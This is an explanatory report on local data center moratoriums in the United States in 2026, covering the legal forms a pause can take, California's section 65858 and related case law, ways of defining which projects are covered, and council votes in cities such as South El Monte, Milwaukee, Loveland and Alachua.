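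An amendment can treat different kinds of data centers differently. According to Virginia Business, the city council in Virginia Beach, Virginia, asked staff to draft a ban on ordinary and hyperscale data centers. The ban would still allow undersea cable landing sites and colocation facilities, where many companies rent space for their own servers, if they had a conditional-use permit. Mayor Bobby Dyer said the city did not have enough land for large data centers. The draft addresses the worry that D'Attaray reported on the Big Island, because it specifies the facilities the city may need and allows applications for them.

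Conditional-use review suits a government that would accept some data centers in the right place. Officials see the plans for each project and can require quieter generators or a greater distance from homes. They can also exempt small server rooms that only support the business in the same building. If Denver had required such a review, the residents of Elyria-Swansea would probably have learned of DE3 before the steel went up. But the review depends on good standards. If the code has no limits on noise or water, a planning board has little basis for judging an application, and its staff may have to rely on the developer's own studies. Some governments therefore pause first and introduce conditional review afterward.

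The remaining option is a negotiated agreement, in which a developer accepts limits or pays for local improvements in return for something it wants, such as a rezoning or a tax break. Such an agreement can cover a facility that new rules cannot reach, because the owner consents. Denver could still seek one for DE3, for example to limit when CoreSite tests its generators. The city had more leverage when CoreSite was asking for tax breaks, but the company still needs approval for two more buildings, so it has some reason to negotiate.

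Such talks can go wrong for a city, as in Aurora, where Vantage offered to look for another site and wanted the city to delay its rules in the meantime. A council that agrees gives up protection against every other developer in exchange for one company's cooperation. A safer agreement would cover only the company's own project and leave the city free to legislate.

An agreement's limits on noise, water and power also need to bind any owners and operators who come after the company that signed it, and the government needs a way to enforce them. Most of Colorado's data centers are speculative projects whose developers lease server time to other companies, Howard Geller of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project told Booth. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* likewise points out that an operator may serve many companies that had no part in the original development.

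## Choosing the legal form: South El Monte and the rules in different states

The legal form a council chooses for a data center moratorium determines how many votes it needs, how soon the pause begins and how long it can last. State law often limits the choice. A California city can stop approvals on the night it votes, but only for 45 days at first. A Texas city must go through about three months of procedure before a 90-day pause can begin.

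### Resolutions, ordinances and orders

A resolution is a formal statement or instruction from a council. It usually needs only a simple majority in one vote and takes effect immediately. Councils use resolutions to order a study, tell staff to draft a law or put a question to voters. Monterey Park, a city east of Los Angeles, used *Resolution No. 2026-R6* (2026) to place a data center ban on its June ballot. But a resolution generally cannot change an ordinance, such as a zoning code. If the code makes data centers a permitted use and the council pauses them by resolution alone, a developer whose project meets the code's standards can argue that the city must still approve it.

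An ordinance is a local law, so it can suspend part of the zoning code. An ordinary ordinance also needs only a majority, but it takes longer. The council typically publishes a notice, introduces the text at a first reading and adopts it at a second. Zoning changes often go to a planning commission as well. In California, section 25131 of the Government Code, reprinted in a California Legislature bill, bars counties from passing an ordinary ordinance within five days of introducing it. Ordinances often don't take effect until some time after the final vote. Coachella, a city near Palm Springs, adopted a permanent ban on August 26 that was to take effect 30 days later, according to *Coachella Council Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026). Developers can file applications in the meantime, as Microsoft did in Aurora. A procedural mistake, such as a missing public notice, can also give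 them grounds to challenge the ordinance.

An urgency ordinance takes effect immediately, but the council usually needs a supermajority to pass it and must state the facts that make the matter urgent. Seattle's June pause was an emergency law of this kind. Such an ordinance can fail for lack of votes, or later in court if a judge finds that the stated facts do not amount to an emergency.

An interim zoning ordinance is a temporary land-use law that blocks new projects while officials write permanent rules. City councils and county boards adopt these ordinances through the ordinary procedure or as urgency ordinances, and state law often limits how long they last. They are open to legal challenge if the government is not actually doing any planning, and they can expire before the permanent rules are ready.

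A mayor or city manager can act faster than a council by ordering staff to stop processing applications. The order can take effect the same day, but it applies only to the departments and decisions that the official controls. New York's statewide pause is limited in the same way, because it binds only one state agency. A mayor generally cannot suspend the zoning code, so a developer who is entitled to a permit can ask a court to make the city issue it. An order is therefore most useful for the few days or weeks before a council can vote.

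### California's section 65858

California combines the urgency ordinance and the interim zoning ordinance in section 65858 of its Government Code. The version that FindLaw lists as current on January 1, 2026, applies to counties and to all cities, including those with their own charters. It lets them skip the usual zoning procedure and prohibit uses that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal they are studying or intend to study within a reasonable time.

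A pause requires a four-fifths vote of the council or county board. Two opponents can therefore block it on a five-member council, where it needs four votes, and on San Diego's nine-member council, where it needs eight.

The ordinance must also contain findings that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat" and that approving more permits, or other permissions that zoning requires, would result in that threat. Evidence that data centers are noisy or use a lot of water is therefore not enough by itself, because the council has to connect the harm to approvals it would otherwise give.

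The first term lasts 45 days. Ten days before it ends, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the conditions that led to the pause. When Coachella considered a moratorium in June, city staff proposed having this report ready within 35 days and scheduling a hearing on an extension.

A council can extend the pause in two ways. After public notice and a hearing, it can add 10 months and 15 days, for a total of about one year, and later add one more year. If it gave notice and held a hearing before the original vote, it can instead add 22 months and 15 days at once, for a total of about two years. Every extension needs another four-fifths vote and the same findings, and the whole pause can last no more than two years. Desert Hot Springs has already extended its data center pause to two years, according to The Palm Springs Post.

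Once a pause ends, a council can adopt a new one under section 65858 only in response to a different event or set of circumstances. Any later interim ordinance covering the same property ends when the first one does.

Voters may not be able to prolong a pause either. Tiburon, a town north of San Francisco, adopted a 45-day construction moratorium under section 65858 in October 1985, and its voters later approved another temporary moratorium. In *Bank of the Orient v. Town of Tiburon*, an appeals court affirmed that the voters' measure was invalid (Racanelli, 1990).

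Monterey Park used a moratorium to block data centers while it worked toward a permanent ban. On January 21, 2026, its council adopted an interim urgency ordinance for Saturn Park, a business district, and later extended the moratorium to the whole city, according to City Council Transcripts (2026). The council then lengthened the moratorium to January 2027, told staff to draft an ordinary ordinance banning data centers, and put the ban on the June ballot. City Attorney Karl Berger told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that combining these measures put the city in the strongest legal position. The combination also meant that the city would not immediately reopen to applications if the ordinance was delayed or voters rejected the ban.

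### What counts as an immediate threat

The required findings are the easiest part of a California moratorium to challenge. In a letter to cities and counties, the California Attorney General (2023) warned against using urgency ordinances to block housing and reviewed how courts had treated earlier ones. The letter concerns housing, but the requirement to show a current and immediate threat applies to every kind of development.

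Courts have usually accepted that a threat is immediate when a project is close to approval. In a Redding case, the city would have approved the permit within 30 days if not for the ordinance. Sutter County, which then had 65,000 people, successfully defended a pause that preserved a countywide vote on plans for a new community of 140,000.

In 2019, an appeals court ruled against Huntington Park, which had temporarily barred new charter schools, citing traffic and the loss of land for tax-paying businesses. As evidence of urgency, the city pointed to at least five inquiries and several meetings with school representatives. The court held that "mere inquiries, requests, and meetings" did not amount to a current and immediate threat.

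The attorney general's letter also relies on *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (Sills, 1999) for the principle that these ordinances are meant for cases where an approval is imminent. That could be a problem for cities that refuse to accept or process new data center applications, as Irwindale would under the ordinance described in its *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). A developer could argue that reviewing an application threatens nobody, because the review does not approve it.

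### South El Monte's 45-day pause

South El Monte is a small city in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles. On October 6, 2026, its council unanimously passed two urgency ordinances that pause development of data centers and battery energy storage systems for 45 days. The council also planned to consider permanent bans on both at a later meeting (Greenspon, 2026, *South El Monte Puts 45 Day Moratorium on Data Center and Battery*).

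No one was developing a data center in the city. But the city had recently rejected the Lexington-Gallatin Warehouse, and some residents were worried about the site because the developer, Magellan Value Partners, still owned it. Community organizers wanted the council to act before anyone proposed a data center there or elsewhere. Amy Smith told the council that data centers harm air, water, electricity and health.

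Several construction workers and union representatives opposed the pause because they wanted the jobs. Cherie Cabral, a spokesperson for the Western Steel Council and a construction labor-management trust, also said it was illegal because a hum that "could be audible" is not the current and immediate harm that section 65858 requires. Frankie Jimenez of Iron Workers Local 416 agreed that data centers should go through a reasonable review but said the city could develop any extra safeguards "through the normal planning process."

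Cabral's objection is serious. Huntington Park lost even though it had inquiries from schools, while South El Monte had only a rejected warehouse and an owner whose plans were unknown. The ordinances' written findings may contain stronger evidence, but nothing Greenspon reported from the meeting suggests the city was about to approve a data center. Jimenez's alternative also has a weakness, because the normal planning process would leave the city open to applications for months.

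A lawsuit is unlikely to cut short a 45-day pause. A developer with no project has little reason to sue, and a court might not rule before the pause ends. An extension is riskier because the council must make the findings again, this time for a period long enough to delay a real project.

Pausing before anyone applies, as South El Monte did, helps a city avoid vested rights, but in California it makes an immediate threat harder to show. Such a threat was easier to show in Coachella, which adopted its 45-day pause in June after a proposal for a "Coachella Valley Technology Campus" had drawn strong opposition.

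### Why the pause included batteries

Battery energy storage systems hold electricity from the grid and release it later. Some are large commercial facilities, separate from the backup batteries inside a data center. A few weeks before South El Monte's vote, a battery storage unit exploded in La Verne, another San Gabriel Valley city. Smith told the council that people had evacuated homes and campuses, some schools had sheltered in place, and fire officials had warned that the batteries could reignite.

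No Data Centers San Gabriel Valley and similar groups also oppose battery storage on the grounds that it supports data centers, LAist reported. But batteries can serve the grid with no data center nearby, and cities were pausing battery projects before the recent wave of data center moratoriums. Escondido, near San Diego, temporarily prohibited new commercial battery storage in October 2024, according to the city's *10-Day Report Regarding Measures Taken to Alleviate Conditions Which Led to Adoption*. Covina, in the San Gabriel Valley, extended a similar pause to May 2026 (City of Covina, 2025).

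Los Angeles County described battery storage as distinct from data centers in a motion, and it is writing separate siting and safety standards for battery storage. Because the two uses differ, it makes sense for South El Monte to use two ordinances. The La Verne fire is evidence that batteries can be dangerous, but it does not justify a pause on data centers. To justify the battery pause, the city would also have to show that it was close to approving a battery facility. With separate ordinances, a court could strike down the data center pause and leave the battery pause in place.

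### When the South El Monte pause could end

South El Monte's 45-day pause began on October 6 and would end on November 20, 2026, unless extended. No news outlet appears to have reported an extension by early December, so the pause may have expired. If the council extended it in time, it could last until about October 5, 2028, at the latest. The table gives the steps for South El Monte and for San Diego, whose 45-day pause appears to use the same statute.

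| Step under section 65858 | South El Monte | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Council adopts the pause | October 6, 2026 | October 27, 2026 |
| Written report due | November 10, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| First 45 days end | November 20, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| End after an extension of 10 months and 15 days | October 5, 2027 | October 26, 2027 |
| End after a further year | October 5, 2028 | October 26, 2028 |

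Cities may differ by a day in how they count these periods. Coachella's first extension runs through June 4, 2027, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella council unanimously extends data center ban into 2027* (2026). That is exactly one year after the original vote and one day later than the table's method gives. By Coachella's count, South El Monte's limit would be October 6, 2028.

If the moratorium expired, South El Monte's council could still ban data centers through an ordinary ordinance, but it could not pass a second interim ordinance for the same reasons. A new proposal for the warehouse site might count as a different circumstance and allow a second one, but the developer would already have started by then.

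Without an extension, Coachella would have had no protection for almost ten weeks between its temporary pause and its permanent ban. The city council adopted a 45-day pause on June 4, extended it on July 8 and passed the ban on August 26. The original pause would have ended on July 19, and the ban took effect in late September.

### San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco

San Diego's council voted unanimously on October 27 to halt the permitting, approval and development of data centers for 45 days. The previous week, a local developer had suggested building one near Old Town, on the site of the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). A specific developer and site give San Diego better evidence than South El Monte had. But the project was only a suggestion and still far from getting a permit,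 so the evidence might not be enough under the Huntington Park ruling.

KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes Mayor Todd Gloria thanking the council for its "unanimous ratification of the temporary moratorium." The word "ratification" suggests that the mayor had already acted and that the council's vote gave the pause firmer legal authority. The first 45 days end on December 11, which is the city's deadline to extend the pause if it has not already done so.

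San Jose's council followed on November 17 with a temporary ban on data center projects while the city writes standards for them. *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (Menconi, 2026) attributes the decision to growing public pressure. If the council used section 65858, the first term would end on January 1, 2027, and the written report would be due on December 22. The council would have to schedule a hearing on any extension around the holidays.

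On the same day, San Francisco's supervisors voted to extend an existing pause by ten months (Newman, 2026, *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months*).

### Wisconsin and Texas

In Wisconsin, a city can impose a longer moratorium with a single vote. Milwaukee's council unanimously approved one on October 13 that lasts for one year or until the city adopts permanent rules, whichever comes first. *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) reports that state law allows a six-month extension. The law is probably section 66.1002 of the Wisconsin Statutes, which covers development moratoriums and sets the same limits.

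With the extension, Milwaukee's pause could last until about April 2028, six months short of California's maximum. But Milwaukee's staff can work for a year before the council has to vote again, while a California city must report on its progress after five weeks and win a second supermajority vote within 45 days. The California schedule gives opponents more chances to end a pause that is not producing rules, but it also requires staff to spend more time on reports and hearings.

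In Texas, a city must finish most of the procedure before a pause starts. Chapter 212 of the state's Local Government Code governs these moratoriums. The City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* estimates that the state-mandated process takes about three months. A city can then halt building permits for 90 days and extend the pause up to 180 days.

This is why a unanimous vote in Fort Worth on August 11 did not stop any construction. The council only agreed to begin work on a 90-day halt, which would start in February 2027 if members approve it (Lopez, 2026, *Data center moratorium takes first steps after Fort Worth City Council's unanimous*). If San Antonio's estimate holds for Fort Worth, state procedure accounts for only about half of the six-month wait, and the city's own schedule presumably accounts for the rest. In early December, Fort Worth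 still had no moratorium in force.

Developers can keep working while a Texas city prepares a moratorium. Since the August vote, Fort Worth's council has approved a site plan for a data center that was already in the permitting process, according to the Texas news site Deceleration. Other developers also have months to submit applications before the moratorium could begin in February. A 90-day halt would then end in May, lasting half as long as the wait before it.

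At a special meeting of San Antonio's council, Deceleration counted only four firm supporters of a moratorium, although most members favored changing the development code to regulate where data centers can operate. Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones was "not ready to commit to a moratorium" and wanted to see what else the city could do. City staff had already held three sessions with interested groups and drafted code amendments for public review.

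The case for going straight to permanent rules is stronger in Texas than in California, where a council can adopt a pause in one evening and write the rules while it is in effect. A Texas council that spends three months obtaining a three-month pause may do better to put that effort into the rules, especially if staff already have a draft. A pause would still be useful if problems arose with the draft, but the council would have to start the procedure well before it knew whether it needed one.

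## Defining which projects are stopped: Milwaukee, Loveland and Berthoud

A data center moratorium stops only the projects that fit its definitions. Milwaukee's applies to data centers of any size, while Loveland, Colorado's covers those of 10 megawatts (MW) or more. Durham County, North Carolina, exempts some buildings that could draw several times that much power. Councils also have to decide whether to cover expansions, hospital server rooms and applications already filed. They must also decide which permits city staff have to stop issuing.

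### Milwaukee: a pause on data centers of any size

Milwaukee's zoning code does not define data centers. Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic began drafting rules for them in 2025, when developers were proposing very large campuses in smaller Wisconsin communities. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium* describes her initial framework, which sorted data centers by floor area. Those of 20,000 square feet or less could open without a legislative hearing if they met the city's noise rules and used closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid. Those of up to 60,000 square feet would need approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals, and larger ones would need a site-specific zoning change.

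A 20,000-square-foot threshold would miss projects like the one disputed in June 2026 at Midtown Center. A developer wanted to put self-storage and a data center in the back of a vacant Walmart and reserve other parts of the site for housing and possibly a library. News reports gave the data center's size as 19,000 square feet, while Lafayette Crump, the city's development commissioner, described it as about 100 by 200 feet, or 20,000 square feet. Either size fits the draft's lowest tier.

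The application described the project as a "data processing/computer services/computational research facility" and never used the term "data center." A nondisclosure agreement kept the operator's name secret. At a June 29 hearing, 39 people spoke against the project and six spoke for it, according to the City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026). Opponents worried about noise, flooding, water use and electric bills. Supporters said the project would end blight and called the server room small. Crump said the server room would use minimal water or power. The commission postponed its decision, and the developer later dropped the data center.

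Residents got that hearing because the project needed an exception to special zoning rules for Midtown Center. Dimitrijevic's draft would not have given them a hearing, because the project was too small and the developer had applied before the draft's rules existed.

Dimitrijevic wanted to go straight to permanent rules and developed the moratorium as a backup. But she had revised the draft rules to allow data centers only on heavy industrial land, which cut the number of potential sites from about 2,400 to 600. The City Attorney's Office decided that this change was large enough to require new public notice, which delayed the rules until at least October. The council passed a one-year pause 13–0 on October 13, with two members absent. It covers facilities of any size and expansions of existing ones, although a press release from Dimitrijevic had described a pause only on "large-scale" construction.

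Under the moratorium, developers can still propose a data center, but only as a detailed planned development, which requires public hearings and approval by both the plan commission and the council. The draft rules required this procedure only for data centers above 60,000 square feet, so the moratorium effectively applies their strictest tier to every project.

The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and the construction group Building Advantage warned that a pause could drive away investment, jobs and tax revenue. Council President José Pérez had urged planners to consider data centers' possible fiscal benefits as well as their costs. Dimitrijevic said she did not want to stifle economic development, while a cosponsor, Alex Brower, called the vote "a message to the tech barons," Jannene reported.

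The city's planning manager, Tanya Fonseca, does not expect hyperscale projects in Milwaukee because the city has too little available land. Microsoft and Vantage are building theirs on the rural edges of the metropolitan area. If Fonseca is right, the city will lose little hyperscale investment to the pause, which weakens the business groups' objection. But a pause limited to hyperscale projects would also have stopped almost nothing, because the projects developers might realistically propose are small ones in existing neighborhoods, like the one at Midtown.

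The moratorium's first test came within a month. Data Holdings operates a 46,000-square-foot data center on the west side for the Forest County Potawatomi tribe. The company publicly supported the moratorium (Morales, 2026, *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium*). On November 9, *Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) reported that a tribe-owned entity wanted a 59,000-square-foot expansion.

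Focal News' *Forest County Potawatomi Plans 25% Data Center Expansion in Milwaukee* (2026) instead gives 59,000 square feet as the total after the expansion. Under the draft rules, a data center of that size would fall just below the limit for the middle tier, while one of 105,000 square feet would be far above it. But the moratorium covers an expansion of either size. The tribe argues that an earlier zoning agreement exempts the site, though the council would still have to approve the project. In mid-November, the company had not settled on a final size and was still working out with the city how the moratorium applied.

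### Floor area or megawatts

Floor area is the easiest threshold to enforce because planners can read it off a drawing. Durham County commissioners voted 4–1 for a nine-month moratorium that runs through May 2027 and exempts data centers under 100,000 square feet. Residents had asked the board to remove the exemption, while the Research Triangle Foundation, which spoke for 400 companies in the area's research park, asked the board to keep it. Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* calls square footage a poor proxy for a data center's effect on a river because water demand rises with power use.

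Bommarito's figures for hyperscale buildings, 200 to 400 watts per square foot, support that criticism. The table applies them to several floor-area thresholds. Most small data centers use less power per square foot, so the results show how much power a developer could fit under each threshold rather than how much a typical building would draw.

| Place | Floor-area threshold | Possible power draw at the threshold |
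|---|---|---|
| Madison, Wisconsin | 10,000 square feet | 2–4 MW |
| Milwaukee (earlier draft) | 20,000 square feet | 4–8 MW |
| Mattoon, Illinois | 21,780 square feet | 4–9 MW |
| Durham County | 100,000 square feet | 20–40 MW |
| Minneapolis (downtown only) | 350,000 square feet | 70–140 MW |

Mattoon's threshold equals half an acre. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the pause also covers land up to 1.5 miles outside the city, where Mattoon has zoning authority. In Minneapolis, the exemption for buildings under 350,000 square feet applied only in the downtown core, and the moratorium was due to run through November 21, 2026, according to Daily Planet DC (2026). A looser threshold can be justified downtown, where there is little room for a large campus, but a building just under 350,000 square feet could still draw as much power as a hyperscale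 site.

A threshold in megawatts is closer to what worries residents, but harder to check. A drawing does not show how much power a tenant will use, so planners depend on the developer's engineering documents or its request to the utility. Power use also only roughly indicates water use, because two facilities with the same load can use very different amounts of water depending on how they cool their servers.

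A pause with no threshold avoids these measurement problems, and developers can't escape it by keeping a project just under a limit. But it can also stop small facilities that wouldn't bother anyone, so its exemptions matter more.

### Loveland, Berthoud and Raleigh

On September 15, Loveland's city council suspended land-use applications for data centers that use at least 10 MW or have "industrial-scale cooling infrastructure." This definition comes from The NoCo Herald's *Loveland pauses data center land-use applications at 10 megawatts and above* (2026). The site uses AI to generate all its articles from local documents, in this case a city news release. Council members had signaled that they would impose a pause at an earlier meeting, where residents holding "No Data Centers" signs packed the chamber, according to 1310 KFKA's *Loveland City Council Backs Pause On Large Data Centers*.

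At hyperscale densities, a building needs only 25,000 to 50,000 square feet to draw 10 MW, so Loveland's pause covers facilities much smaller than a hyperscale campus. The cooling test can also cover a smaller data center with a large cooling plant. How many it covers depends on what counts as "industrial-scale," which also concerned critics of the Big Island's bill.

No developer had a data center application pending in Loveland, and the city had signed no nondisclosure agreements. But its code allows every type of data center as a permitted use in six zones, with no public hearing. The moratorium suspended this route to approval before anyone had used it. It began in October and lasts up to 12 months, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland’s yearlong data-center moratorium began in October, staff says* (2026).

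Loveland staff want to keep the 10 MW threshold in the permanent rules. The NoCo Herald's *Loveland staff propose public hearings for larger data centers* (2026) describes a proposal under which smaller facilities without industrial cooling would remain a permitted use. Larger ones could go only in certain industrial zones and would need a neighborhood meeting, a planning commission hearing and council approval.

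At an October 27 study session, one council member favored banning hyperscale centers. Another wanted more information before ruling out a colocation project that might benefit the city. A third opposed hyperscale centers but asked whether the code could address colocation centers of up to 25 MW. The 10 MW threshold could therefore still change.

The Loveland council has scheduled a session on power and water for December 8, 2026, with utility officials and consultants as speakers, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland Council to hold Dec. 8 study session on data center power* (2026). Staff had not drafted any regulations by mid-October and aimed to bring proposals to the council by late spring or early summer of 2027. That would leave only a few months before the suspension ends.

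Berthoud, a smaller town south of Loveland, was more divided than Milwaukee. Its trustees voted 5–2 on September 22 for a one-year pause on data center applications (Heltzell 2026, *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications*). Counted from the vote, the pause would end in September 2027, so it should still have been in force in early December.

Larimer County had already stopped taking data center applications for the land around Loveland and Berthoud. Its definition sets no numerical threshold and covers large-scale data processing, networking equipment and "industrial-scale computing." The September votes made it harder to avoid the county's pause by building inside Loveland or Berthoud, although a developer could still apply to build an 8 MW project with ordinary cooling in Loveland.

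On September 15, the day of Loveland's vote, the city council in Raleigh, North Carolina, told the city attorney to draft a six-month halt on development approvals for "major" data centers only. The City of Raleigh's *City Council to Hold Public Hearing on Temporary Moratorium* (2026) announced a hearing for October 6. If the council adopted the pause that night with immediate effect, it would end in early April 2027. The ordinance needs a measurable definition of "major." Without one, a developer with a 12 MW project could not know whether to apply, and staff could treat two similar projects differently.

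### Expansions, conversions and server rooms

A pause that covers only new buildings lets an existing operator double the size of its site. Broomfield, Colorado, avoided this by including expanded facilities of 10 MW or more in the 18-month moratorium its council unanimously approved in July, according to Denver7's *Broomfield approves 18-month pause on data center development* (2026). Replacing old servers with denser ones can also increase a site's power use without adding floor area. A draft moratorium from the City of Savannah, Georgia, exempts equipment replacement only if it does not bring the facility's capacity to 10 MW or more.

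A moratorium needs wording that covers conversions, because a developer may use an existing building, as the Midtown project would have done with an empty store. An August committee agenda describes Milwaukee's ordinance as a pause in the "establishment and development" of data centers, and "establishment" is broad enough to cover a conversion. Savannah's draft would stop the conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, even one that used less than 10 MW.

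Labels can hide what a project is. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that officials in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, warn local governments about vague descriptions such as "light industrial." A definition works better if it describes what the building does. Savannah's definition covers any facility whose primary purpose is to house computer systems and related equipment for storing, processing or distributing data, which would include a "computational research facility" that consisted mostly of servers.

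Hospitals, universities and offices have server rooms, and few councils want to stop those. Madison's moratorium applies only to data centers that are the principal use of a property. It exempts one that serves a research lab or office building, according to IB Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*. Cleveland also paused only "standalone, principal-use" projects. The principal-use test is simple, but a developer could try to pass off a large data center as part of a small office.

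In Hillsboro, Oregon, a data center is a primary use if it exceeds 20% of the site's floor area, 20% of the original construction value, or either 20% or 20 MW of the site's electrical service capacity, according to the city's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026).

Suppose a hospital has 500,000 square feet of buildings and 10 MW of electrical service, and plans a 15,000-square-foot server room that draws 2.5 MW. The room would take up 3% of the floor area but use 25% of the electrical capacity. Under Hillsboro's rule it would count as a primary use, and the moratorium would stop it. In Madison it would probably be exempt because it serves the hospital. A city that adopts percentages could avoid stopping such a room by also exempting servers that only support another business or institution on the same site.

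### Pending applications and the acts that stop

Developers and residents often care most about projects already under review. Indianapolis halted approvals of new data centers through 2027, but Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the measure would not stop three the city had already approved, including a $2 billion campus on the site of a former Ford plant. Savannah's draft would freeze pending applications but preserve their filing dates. It would exempt a new large data center only if its developer already had a building permit and had spent substantial sums relying on it. Such exemptions protect vested rights, and a local government that ignores those rights risks a lawsuit.

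Jefferson County, Colorado, exempted land from its moratorium if a planned development already zoned it for data centers, according to Denver7's *Jefferson County imposes temporary moratorium on development of new data centers*. Milwaukee's exemption allows new approvals, so it could let through projects that nobody has proposed yet.

The ordinance must also say what officials must stop doing. If it bars only final approvals, as Raleigh's proposal appears to, judging by its announcement, staff may still accept and review applications. Several projects could then be ready for approval on the day the pause ends. Reviewing applications during the pause saves developers time, but it takes up staff time needed to write the new rules. A ban on accepting applications avoids a backlog of projects awaiting approval.

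Loveland's suspension covers accepting, processing and approving land-use applications. A developer who already had land-use approval might still get a building permit, but this matters little because the city has no applications. Broomfield's ordinance also covers site plans and building permits. Milton, Georgia, included rezonings, land disturbance permits and business licenses, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026).

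According to the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*, every new use in the city needs a zoning certificate before it can occupy land, a building or a rented space, and the city stopped issuing these certificates for data centers above its threshold. The moratorium therefore also covers a data center that moves into an existing building without major construction.

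### Splitting a project or building in phases

Any threshold gives developers a reason to divide a project. Under Milwaukee's earlier draft, a single data center of 38,000 square feet would have needed approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals. Two neighboring data centers of 19,000 square feet each could have avoided that requirement unless the rules counted them together. Similarly, a company could stay below a 10 MW threshold by dividing a 24 MW campus into three 8 MW buildings, each on its own lot and with a different legal owner.

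Broomfield's definition counts the projected load of "one or more buildings," so a developer cannot avoid it just by putting the servers in separate buildings, according to Hoodline's *Broomfield Slams Brakes on Mega Data Centers* (2026). It is less clear whether the definition would also combine the loads of buildings with different owners.

Savannah's draft explicitly adds up the capacity of data centers that are within 1,000 feet of one another, share infrastructure such as a substation or cooling system, or are under common ownership or control. Two companies count as commonly controlled if one owns at least 25% of the other, they have the same managers, or they are partners in the project. The three 8 MW buildings would therefore count as one 24 MW data center.

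Phasing, such as applying for 8 MW now and another 8 MW next year, is harder to prevent. Savannah's draft measures designed capacity and lets officials look at the developer's request to the utility as well as its building plans. If the developer has asked the utility for 16 MW, the first phase already exceeds the 10 MW threshold. If it has asked for only 8 MW, the first phase can go ahead, but the moratorium would stop the second because it would expand the site beyond 10 MW.

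The draft also forbids anyone to "structure, divide, phase, or otherwise arrange" a project to avoid its limits. The city manager would consider, among other things, whether the developer had planned, marketed or financed several projects as one. The manager would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to the mayor and aldermen within 30 days.

These provisions can be too broad. Savannah's applies when any one of its conditions is met, so two unrelated companies with 6 MW data centers on opposite sides of a street would count as a single 12 MW facility. Two small data centers that draw power from the same substation might also count as one. Requiring common control as well as proximity or shared equipment would exempt unrelated neighbors, but the city would then have to prove who controls each company.

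## Winning the vote: Alachua, Memphis and the November ballot

A local moratorium usually needs several votes before it can stop construction. In September 2026, the mayor of Alachua, Florida, cut off a motion for a pause, but three weeks later the city commission approved one on first reading. In Memphis, Tennessee, a proposal for a long pause passed two votes but failed the third. On November 3, voters in 10 states voted directly on data center questions and favored limits in 40 of 41 cases.

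### How a proposal reaches a final vote

Residents are often the first to ask for a moratorium, during a council's public comment period, but only a council member can make the motion, and another member usually has to second it. The presiding officer, often the mayor, runs the debate and can delay a motion. Staff then draft an ordinance, and the council votes on it at two or more readings, hearing from the public again before the final vote.

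A moratorium that passes its first reading is not yet in effect. In North Port, Florida, hundreds of people came to a hearing on an 18-month moratorium, and the city commission approved the first reading 4–1 after hours of comment. The moratorium still needed a second vote, which the commission had scheduled for September 22, according to Sarasota Magazine's *Data Debate*. Until then, the developer of a proposed 896,000-square-foot data center could keep working through the city's review. Commissioner Demetrius Petrow, who cast the one vote against, wanted a stricter measure that would stop work on the pending application entirely.

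Cheyenne's proposed one-year pause on data centers lost 8–1 at its second reading in May, after hours of testimony on both sides. Its sponsor, Mark Moody, wanted city staff to spend the year studying their effects on the environment, electric rates, the grid, water and public welfare. Some councilors replied that the city already had those answers, according to Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026).

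A council can also put off a decision by ending its meeting. On a Monday night in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, council members were due to vote on a moratorium and discuss a proposed 54,000-square-foot data center. They adjourned before reaching either item and rescheduled the meeting for Friday morning, according to FOX 9's *Inver Grove Heights City Council meeting cut short before data center vote*. Residents booed and demanded a chance to speak. Many working people would find the new time harder to attend.

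Sponsors can often win over doubtful colleagues by shortening a proposed moratorium. Laura Bellis, a city councilor in Tulsa, Oklahoma, asked for 12 months and accepted nine, and the council then approved the moratorium unanimously. *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* (OK Energy Today, 2026) reported that Bellis called nine months "a reasonable compromise" that gave planners enough time to prepare recommendations. The measure also exempted a proposed data center called Project Anthem.

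A moratorium may need only a bare majority to pass. In August, commissioners in Lakeland, Florida, voted 4–3 for a one-year pause on data centers and other businesses expected to use at least 50 MW. According to LkldNow (2026), public anger over Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center, led to the vote, and the pause took effect immediately.

### Alachua: from a blocked motion to a first reading

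Alachua is a small city in Alachua County, northwest of Gainesville. In early September the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was campaigning there for a permanent ban on data centers rather than a pause. It objected to listing them as an allowed industrial use in the city's comprehensive plan, the long-range document that zoning has to follow. In *If Alachua Doesn’t Ban Data Centers, It Is Opening the Door* (2026), the group urged residents to attend a planning board meeting on September 8 and ask the board to recommend removing that use. It argued that once the plan allowed data centers, the city would be debating only where to put them and on what conditions.

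Six days later, Vice Mayor Jennifer Ringersen asked the city commission for a 12-month pause on all data center development, during which the city would issue no new permits to data center developers. Mayor Walter Welch abruptly killed the motion. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission unofficially tables data center discussion* (2026) describes a chaotic exchange that left commissioners at odds and residents unsure what had happened. The commission had set the subject aside without formally tabling it or voting on the pause.

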